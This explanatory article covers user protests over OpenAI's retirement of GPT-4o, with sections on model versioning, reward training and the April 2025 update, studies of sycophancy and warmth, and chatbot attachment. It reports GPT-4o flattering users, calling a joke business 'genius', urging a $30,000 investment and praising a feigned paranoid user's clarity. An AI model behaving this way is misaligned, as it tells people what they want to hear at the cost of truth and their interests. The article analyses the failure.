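# User resistance to retiring older chatbot models

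## How chatbot models are replaced and retired

User resistance to the retirement of chatbot models is a form of consumer protest. When a company replaces the artificial-intelligence model behind its chatbot with a newer one, most users carry on, but some object because they valued the old model's particular manner, whether as a tool or as a companion. The main case is GPT-4o, which the American company OpenAI released in May 2024 for its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days for paying customers, and removed it again in February 2026. Users who opposed the removals called their movement Keep4o, after their hashtag.

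### How a model reaches its users

ChatGPT is an application, and the model is the trained network that computes its replies. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. When someone types a message, the app sends it with the earlier conversation to OpenAI's servers, where the model computes a reply for the app to display. The user's phone holds the app but none of the weights. A model that runs on the provider's servers in this way is called a hosted model, and people can use it only as long as the provider keeps serving it.

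ChatGPT users cannot refuse a model change, because it takes place on OpenAI's computers. Their next message goes to whichever model is running there. A games console owner who dislikes a software update can refuse it and keep using the old version, perhaps without some online features, until the hardware fails. ChatGPT users can save transcripts of what the old model wrote, but they cannot use them to generate new replies from it.

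Models with open weights are the exception, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them indefinitely, and the maker cannot recall them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its running record of changes to ChatGPT, announced two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Two days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, whose weights it had not released, from ChatGPT.

In a chatbot app, a default model replies unless the user chooses another from a menu called the model picker. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave the picker only to subscribers on paid plans. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many users had stayed with the default, then GPT-4o, because the choice of model names was confusing.

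The other route is the API, an interface through which a developer's program, or a user with some technical skill, calls a model outside the app and pays by the amount of text. Each request specifies a model by either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a dated version that does not change while the provider serves it, which OpenAI's documentation describes as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is an undated name that OpenAI may switch from one snapshot to another. Users of the app could not choose a snapshot, because its model picker showed "GPT-4o" without a date.

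### Four ways to lose a model

Users who complain that a company has taken their model away may be describing any of four different events.

Changing the default is the mildest way to replace a model, at least for people with a model picker. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users in August 2025. If it had changed nothing else, subscribers who preferred GPT-4o could have switched back in a couple of clicks. They could do so from 12 August, when GPT-4o returned to the picker for every paid plan. Users on the free plan had no picker, so they lost access to GPT-4o when the default changed, six months before the date usually given for its retirement.

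A provider can also update a model without changing its name. When OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-4o in August 2024, it described the update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and acknowledged in the same note that it could not specify exactly how the responses differed. OpenAI usually published a note about such updates, but the label in the app's model picker stayed the same, so users who did not read release notes could detect a change only from the replies. A provider can also change a model by mistake. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that a later model, GPT-5.2, spent reasoning before it replied, and accidentally shortened it on the "Extended" setting too. OpenAI explained the mistake in a note of 4 February, when it restored the setting.

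Routing means that the system automatically chooses which model answers each message, sometimes overriding the user's selection. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of posts by Keep4o supporters, the independent researcher Wu (2026) writes that routing became a public issue in September 2025. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a different model regardless of which one the user had picked. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. GPT-4o was still running and still in the menu, but a subscriber who selected it could receive a reply from GPT-5. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

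Retirement is the end of access to a model in a given product. Deprecation is the earlier announcement that the model will be withdrawn. Between the two dates, people can keep using the model and prepare to move to its successor, the model to which the provider transfers them. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, there was "no deprecation period at all," as Willison wrote the next day. Accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. Users kept their chat histories, but conversations begun with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5.

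OpenAI uses the word "deprecated" inconsistently. Its *Deprecations* page for developers defines a deprecated model as one with a future shutdown date. Its help article for app users, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, gives 13 February 2026, the day access ended, as the date GPT-4o was "deprecated in ChatGPT". Press reports and forum posts use the word both ways, so a sentence about the "deprecation" of GPT-4o may refer to the advance notice of its withdrawal or to the withdrawal itself.

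A model can be retired from one product and remain available in others. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026 but made no change to the API that day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use the model until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions. ChatGPT's voice and image features continued because they ran on models that OpenAI described as similar to GPT-4o at the base but distinct from the retired text model.

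Developers and app users also had different amounts of warning. Under OpenAI's API policy, developers get at least six months' notice before OpenAI retires a generally available model, and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, including those tuned for chat. Notice for preview models may be as short as two weeks. The company reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. App users had no notice in August 2025 and 15 days in early 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI gave app subscribers more notice, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, another older model.

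### The versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI used the name "GPT-4o" for a series of versions. Its release notes list at least six updates to the model in ChatGPT after launch, dated 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. Some changed skills such as reading uploaded files, and others changed the style of the replies, which many users later said they would miss. OpenAI described the November version's writing, for paying users, as more natural and more aware of its audience. In January the company moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and said that the model now used more emoji. In March it reported that early testers noticed fewer emoji and a better grasp of what users implied in creative and collaborative work.

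OpenAI reverted the April update on 29 April, after four days, because the model's replies had become overly agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. The release notes list only one later change to GPT-4o itself, a 12 May edit to its system instructions (the text a provider places before every conversation) to make image generation more reliable. This suggests that the GPT-4o people defended from August 2025 onwards was essentially the March 2025 version, though providers don't have to publish every change.

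The API's versions differed from ChatGPT's. It offered three snapshots, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, and the plain name gpt-4o pointed to the August one even after ChatGPT had switched to a later version. Developers who wanted the version ChatGPT was using had to request chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias OpenAI had offered since August 2024. Willison listed its price as $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. Unlike the gpt-4o snapshots, chatgpt-4o-latest did not support function calling, which lets a model trigger other software, or fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, according to OpenAI's specification.

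Developers noticed that the API's responses differed from ChatGPT's. In an OpenAI forum thread titled *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a reply, apparently from a staff member, explained that the two names referred to different models and that a new dated version of GPT-4o, with some of ChatGPT's improvements, should follow within weeks. OpenAI had made much the same promise in its release note of 27 March 2025. The dated version was never released. In 2026, Wu found that the November 2024 snapshot was still the most recent.

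When OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, the later ChatGPT version of GPT-4o also became unavailable. People who moved from the app to the API could still request GPT-4o by name, but they would have received a 2024 model without the January and March 2025 updates or the app's system instructions. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o remained available to developers was true of the older snapshots, but these only approximated the 2025 writing style that some users were attached to.

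### The dates of the case

| Date | Product | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | ChatGPT and API | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | Wu |
| 25–29 April 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI updates the model, then reverts the update as overly agreeable | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o without notice | Willison |
| 8–12 August 2025 | ChatGPT | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises to restore GPT-4o, then confirms its return for all paying users | Willison |
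| 2 and 27 September 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI announces, and Turley confirms, the routing of sensitive conversations to other models | Wu |
| 29 January 2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI gives notice of retirement | OpenAI |
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from the app | OpenAI |
| 17 February 2026 | API | OpenAI shuts down chatgpt-4o-latest, after notice on 18 November 2025 | OpenAI |
| 23 October 2026 | API | Shutdown date for the snapshot of May 2024, after notice on 22 April | OpenAI |
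| 14 January 2027 | API | Shutdown date for the snapshots of August and November 2024, after notice on 14 October 2026 | OpenAI |

OpenAI's deprecations page confirms the last two dates. In August 2026, OpenAI listed the May 2024 snapshot for shutdown on 23 October. By mid-November it had removed the snapshot from the list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having happened on schedule. The November list gave 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the two remaining snapshots, with a small model called GPT-6 Luna as the recommended replacement. Customers' fine-tuned versions of those two snapshots are due to shut down the same day.

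Three months' notice is half of what OpenAI's policy sets for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for people who run websites, notes that the company gave no reason for the shorter period. After the shutdown date, the standard API will no longer offer any dated text snapshot of GPT-4o. In some cases, OpenAI may let developers, but not ordinary users, keep a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated computing capacity.

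By Wu's count, GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, from its release to 13 February 2026, and was the default for 451 of them, until GPT-5 launched. Apart from the original ChatGPT model, no other default model had lasted as long. The 641 days include the short gap in August 2025 but exclude the API and the extra weeks in business customers' Custom GPTs. Wu also counts all versions of GPT-4o as one model. The last version had been in ChatGPT for a little over nine months when OpenAI retired it, counting from the rollback of 29 April 2025.

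## How training on user approval shaped GPT-4o

GPT-4o's manner came largely from the last stages of its training, in which OpenAI adjusted the model using scores for its replies. Some of those scores were based on whether users liked the replies. In April 2025 OpenAI added another such score, and the resulting version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

### How a developer tunes a chat model

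A developer first trains a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a chat model. The steps below follow OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the April update.

OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning. It gives the model prompts paired with ideal replies, written by people or existing models, and adjusts the parameters to make similar replies more likely. The model learns the layout and tone of a good answer by imitating these replies.

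Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates replies, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This step doesn't require human-written ideal replies, but someone has to decide what earns a high score. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals. They measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weighted total determines which replies the training favours.

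That total only approximates what OpenAI wants. If users tend to rate praise higher, praise raises the total, and the model will praise people more whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it.

### The update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI combined several changes in the April update to help the model make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature through which ChatGPT draws on a person's earlier conversations. One change was an additional reward signal computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's replies. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

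Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what that signal measured, and it did not publish the weights.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a shift in weights can have this effect. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model generates two replies, one candid and one flattering. The training system scores each reply from 0 to 1 for quality and for user approval.

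| Reply (invented scores) | Quality | Approval | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With a weight of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on approval, the candid reply scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the flattering reply scores 0.66. If only the weights change, to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.72 and the candid one 0.64. The flattering reply is 0.2 lower on quality and 0.5 higher on approval, so it scores higher overall when approval has more than two sevenths of the weight, or about 29%.

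OpenAI could have produced this result without reducing the weight on quality. If quality kept its weight of 0.8 while a new approval signal raised the weight on approval from 0.2 to about 0.53, quality's share of the total would fall from 80% to 60%. Training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so a slight advantage for flattery can become a general tendency in the model.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. It did not say how much each change contributed.

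### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. The new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

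OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. These tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they relied on much the same evidence: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. In the invented example, the flattering reply scores 0.9 on approval and the candid one 0.4, so the flattering model would look like a clear improvement in an A/B test based on approval.

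The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results. It released the update because users in the tests had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

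The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples. In the best known, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length, a user proposed a joke business selling excrement on a stick. The model replied, "It's not just smart — it's genius." VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also encouraged the user to invest $30,000, and described more worrying cases, including one in which a user pretended to have paranoid delusions and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

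Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions to reduce the damage quickly. Willison suspected that the company had removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", but OpenAI did not confirm it. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

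Withdrawing the update removed the new signal, but user approval could still influence the model in other ways. OpenAI already considered whether users like a reply when it designed its rewards. It also used A/B tests in its usual release process, and a company that releases the candidates its users prefer is selecting for approval even if it doesn't train on thumbs-up ratings. The earlier version of GPT-4o that users returned to in late April had come out of that process.

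### Warmth and sycophancy

Warmth and sycophancy often appear together, but they are different properties. Warmth is a friendly and caring style, while sycophancy concerns the substance of a reply, which agrees with, flatters or validates the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. A chatbot could tell a user with a weak business plan, "I can see how much work went into this, and I'd hate to see you lose your savings on it," which is warm and candid. It could also reply, "Assessment: the plan is sound. Proceed," which is sycophantic without being warm.

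The boundary is harder to see in conversations about personal life. A model can acknowledge someone's anger as understandable without endorsing an action, such as shouting at their sister. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Such a reply can contradict the user's words. For example, a model might tell someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them, which is probably what they hoped to hear.

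One experiment by Cheng and colleagues varied the two properties separately. The researchers asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. Half of the replies had a warm, human-like style and half a neutral, machine-like one. Those who read a reply that took their side rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. Style had no significant effect on either measure.

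The model's agreement with participants caused this kind of harm regardless of how friendly it sounded, so making a sycophantic model sound colder would not have helped them. A provider could, in principle, remove the sycophancy and keep the warmth, if its training methods can change one without the other.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic replies

OpenAI's A/B tests suggested that users liked the sycophantic version, at least for a short time. In their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found a similar preference when 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally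 unacceptable".

On seven-point scales, participants rated the sycophantic version 0.46 points (9%) higher than the other version for quality and 0.61 points (13%) higher for how likely they were to use it again. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. After the conversation, they felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. A further experiment, with 801 people, tested whether the apparent source of the advice matters. Participants rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much.

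The live experiment compared approval with condemnation, and people may simply dislike being told by a chatbot that they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They had found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

A later experiment did offer a neutral option. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. These answers suggest that they chose it more because they felt understood than because they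 mistook flattery for good advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these three versions with a baseline that had no special instructions. The baseline was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a standard test, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

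The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of the four versions. In one study, 200 participants discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 participants got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it was instructed to remain respectful. They also trusted it less than the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. Another AI model graded the final emails and rated them about equally good in all four groups.

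Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small benefit from extra flattery could have gone undetected. Still, the results suggest that users rate a model lower when it is more candid than they are used to, and that more flattery than usual does little to raise ratings. A provider that makes its chatbot less sycophantic is therefore likely to get lower ratings from some users, even if the new model is more accurate. All these experiments measured reactions to short conversations, and none followed people who had used one model for months and become attached to it.

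### Whether training for warmth makes a model less reliable

A provider that wants to keep a model's warmth but remove its sycophancy has to separate the two in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that this may be difficult. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

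The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The originals had error rates between 4% and 35%, and training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the five models, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

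Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The researchers concluded that warmth probably caused the warm models' mistakes. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

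*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this conclusion, arguing that the experiment needed a control in which the replies kept their original tone. Shi and colleagues built a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. The original replies harmed performance at least as much as the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 percentage points after training on either the original or the warm replies. On school mathematics problems, it lost 14 points with the original replies and gained 2 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, casual training conversations and short factual test questions.

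Their control addresses a weakness in the earlier study, because rewriting replies to be direct and concise might improve accuracy and so hide damage from the fine-tuning. But some of their own results suggest that warmth does reduce accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to be warm in every reply, its score on trivia questions fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. No training took place in that experiment, so a mismatch in training data cannot explain the drop.

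Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that matched the test subjects more closely. Training on uniformly warm replies to these prompts did little harm to mathematics or factual recall, but it lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training on replies to the same prompts with a tone suited to each subject gave better results in every case. The rebuttal offers less evidence about sycophancy, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time on its test before this training, which left little room for warmth to raise that rate.

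In both studies, "warmth" also covers more than tone. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes its rewriting instructions, which ask for empathy, reassurance and "acknowledging and validating their feelings". Shi and colleagues reused these instructions. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate feelings may well start to validate beliefs too. When asked whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat, one of the warm models said it was "so glad" the user had raised the question and answered that many of them can.

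The experiments suggest that warmth in every reply can make a model less reliable, and that careful training can prevent at least some of that loss. When Shi and colleagues matched the tone to the subject, with firm replies to prompts that invite agreement, all three models became slightly less sycophantic. Neither team tested the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI served in ChatGPT, so their results cannot show how much of that model's sycophancy came from its warmth.

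### The complaints of April and the demands of August

In April 2025 users complained that GPT-4o flattered them, and in August users demanded that OpenAI bring it back. The April complaints were about a short-lived update, while the model OpenAI removed in August was essentially the March version. A user could therefore consistently dislike the April version and miss the March one.

The March version was probably less sycophantic than the April one, but it still had the problem. OpenAI described its replies as "more balanced" and admitted that employees had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. An older version, the November 2024 snapshot, had also shown sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues used four cases in which it had sided with the person whom forum readers blamed for the imagined disputes in their experiments. They chose the cases for that reason, so the cases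 do not show how often this happened, and the snapshot was the API's version, not the one in the app. Some people who wanted GPT-4o back may have been asking partly for a milder form of the sycophancy that others had objected to in April.

The two sets of complaints may also have come from different people. On the day of the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit. According to VentureBeat, she said that some users had enjoyed the recent version's outgoing, emoji-rich personality, especially for brainstorming and design, while others had found it off-putting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy, similarly found that some could no longer trust the chatbot's evaluation of their work, while others valued its validation and used it as a kind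 of therapy. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 0.1% of them would have been half a million people. Two groups of that size could each post many complaints on social media without sharing any members. Only OpenAI holds the account records needed to measure how far the groups overlapped.

The same person could have made both complaints, because crude flattery is easier to notice than subtle flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, remarked that people were talking about GPT-4o's sycophancy that April only because the model was so bad at it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot often described it as "objective" or "fair", about as often as those who talked to a critical one. A user who disliked the April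 version of GPT-4o might therefore have accepted milder validation from the March version as good judgement. If so, people who said in August that they missed GPT-4o's understanding and not its flattery could have been sincere but partly mistaken about what they missed.

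## How attachment to a chatbot forms and what its loss does

Many people who grieved for GPT-4o had talked to it every day for months. Research on how such bonds develop has mainly involved users of Replika, an app made by Luka that gives each user an AI companion with its own name and personality. Replika and another companion app, Soulmate, also provide the closest earlier cases of a company changing or withdrawing a chatbot that people had become attached to.

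### How the bond forms

Much of the research on attachment to chatbots starts from social penetration theory, which psychologists developed to explain relationships between people. According to the theory, two people grow closer by telling each other more about themselves, covering more subjects and more private ones. They continue as long as the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had become friends with a Replika. The friendships typically began with superficial chat, out of curiosity, and moved on to exploring feelings. Those interviews relied on memory, so Skjuve's team followed 25 recent Replika users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022). The relationships formed gradually, though some people confided in the chatbot much earlier than others. Users felt closer to Replika when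 it could interact in many ways and when it met a need for company or self-reflection. Unpredictable events and technical faults hindered the relationships and led some people to end them.

People can become attached to a chatbot without confessing anything to it. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023) followed 28 users for 12 weeks, and some felt that make-believe games or conversations about daily activities were personal or intimate. Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), concludes that the theory mostly fits but needs adapting because the chatbot makes no real disclosures in return for the user's. The three studies were small, two shared participants, and all concerned the same app.

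Chatbots are easy to confide in because they reply at once, at any hour, and never seem tired of the subject. One GPT-4o user drew this contrast with human friends in a post quoted by Lin (2025) in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. Memory lets the chatbot return to what the user said last week, so each conversation builds on earlier ones. A steady persona lets the user predict how the chatbot will react to what they confide next. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, call this steadiness "identity continuity" and propose that it makes trust possible. If they are right, people are most vulnerable to a change of model when the old one has behaved consistently for a long time.

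Psychologists who study attachment look for two functions in a close relationship. A "safe haven" comforts someone in distress, and a "secure base" gives them the confidence to try new things. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Replika users described both, citing an analysis of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 by Laestadius and colleagues (2022). That analysis, *Too human and not human enough*, also found that some users kept up the relationship while describing how it harmed their mental health. Laestadius and colleagues call this pattern emotional dependence and argue that the features behind the benefits can also cause the harm.

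OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant rather than a companion app, but *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that both ChatGPT and Replika gave users a mixture of companionship and practical help. The study surveyed about 200 heavy users of the two and interviewed 30.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two connected studies of ChatGPT in 2025. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to analyze more than three million conversations. Each classifier is a language model that answers a narrow question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name, so no person had to read the text. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion.

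The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users, each of whom had been among the 1,000 most active users of the voice mode on at least one day. For most classifiers, the majority of these people showed the sign being measured in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Because the sample included only heavy users, these figures do not give the share of emotional users in ChatGPT's whole audience, but they suggest that strong emotional use is concentrated in a small group.

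OpenAI also showed some users a short survey in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies. Few respondents called ChatGPT a friend, but both heavy and ordinary users seemed sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress about them. The respondents were self-selected, but the survey still gave OpenAI evidence, nine months before it removed GPT-4o, that a change of personality could upset its users.

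The other study was a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or a free choice), which made nine groups. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 (39%) finished.

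The assigned conditions made small differences. With time spent held constant, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on emotional dependence (on a 1-to-5 scale) and 0.03 points lower on loneliness (on a 1-to-4 scale). Voice users talked for longer, so holding time constant excludes part of the voice's effect. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier but 0.06 points less dependent than those who chose their topics freely. Among heavy users, those assigned impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose freely, which suggests that people can come to rely emotionally on a chatbot they use mainly for practical questions.

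Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The coefficient for daily time was largest for emotional dependence, at 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk, beyond the five-minute minimum. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were near the start, but a break-up halfway through the month could have made someone both lonelier and keener to talk to the chatbot.

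The trial also provides little evidence about people with a strong attachment. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. After the first week, the mean score for emotional dependence was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

### Whether the bond does people good

Keep4o supporters often said that GPT-4o had helped them, and some research has also found benefits from chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts, and another that found causal evidence of reduced loneliness. Reports from current users are weak evidence of the average effect, because people who found the app useless or upsetting have mostly stopped using it.

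Over the four weeks of the ChatGPT trial, participants' loneliness fell slightly (an estimated effect of 0.02 on the four-point scale), and they socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. It therefore gives little support to the claim that ChatGPT relieves loneliness or to the claim that it causes it.

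De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people on Reddit's Replika forums. Respondents rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and rated only a close family member higher. They felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to the brands and apps they used, and the researchers suggest that these users may be more reclusive than most people. A companion may be worth a great deal to such people, but the survey cannot show whether the app relieved their isolation, deepened it or attracted people who were already isolated.

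### What users think they have lost

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users of the companion app Soulmate about its closure in the days before and after it shut down in 2023. Her study, *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), found that most experienced the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. A man called Mike told her that his heart was broken and that he hoped his companion, Anne, could come back, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Users who knew the closure was coming often planned for it with their companions. Most coped by saving the companion's persona and recreating it on another service.

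How people coped with the loss depended on what they thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's account, in which users variously saw the companion as a person, an idea, a body of data, a platform or a mere function. Those who thought it was portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned a permanent death.

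Some of these beliefs fit the technology better than others, because users can take text with them but not the model.

| What the user takes the companion to be | What the user can move to another service | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| A persona, with a name, a history and a way of talking | A written description, used as instructions for another model | The old model's way of playing the part |
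| The shared history | Saved transcripts, summaries and lists of remembered facts | Anything the user did not save |
| The model | Nothing, unless the provider releases the weights | The model itself |
| The platform, with its voice, layout and features | Nothing | The whole service |

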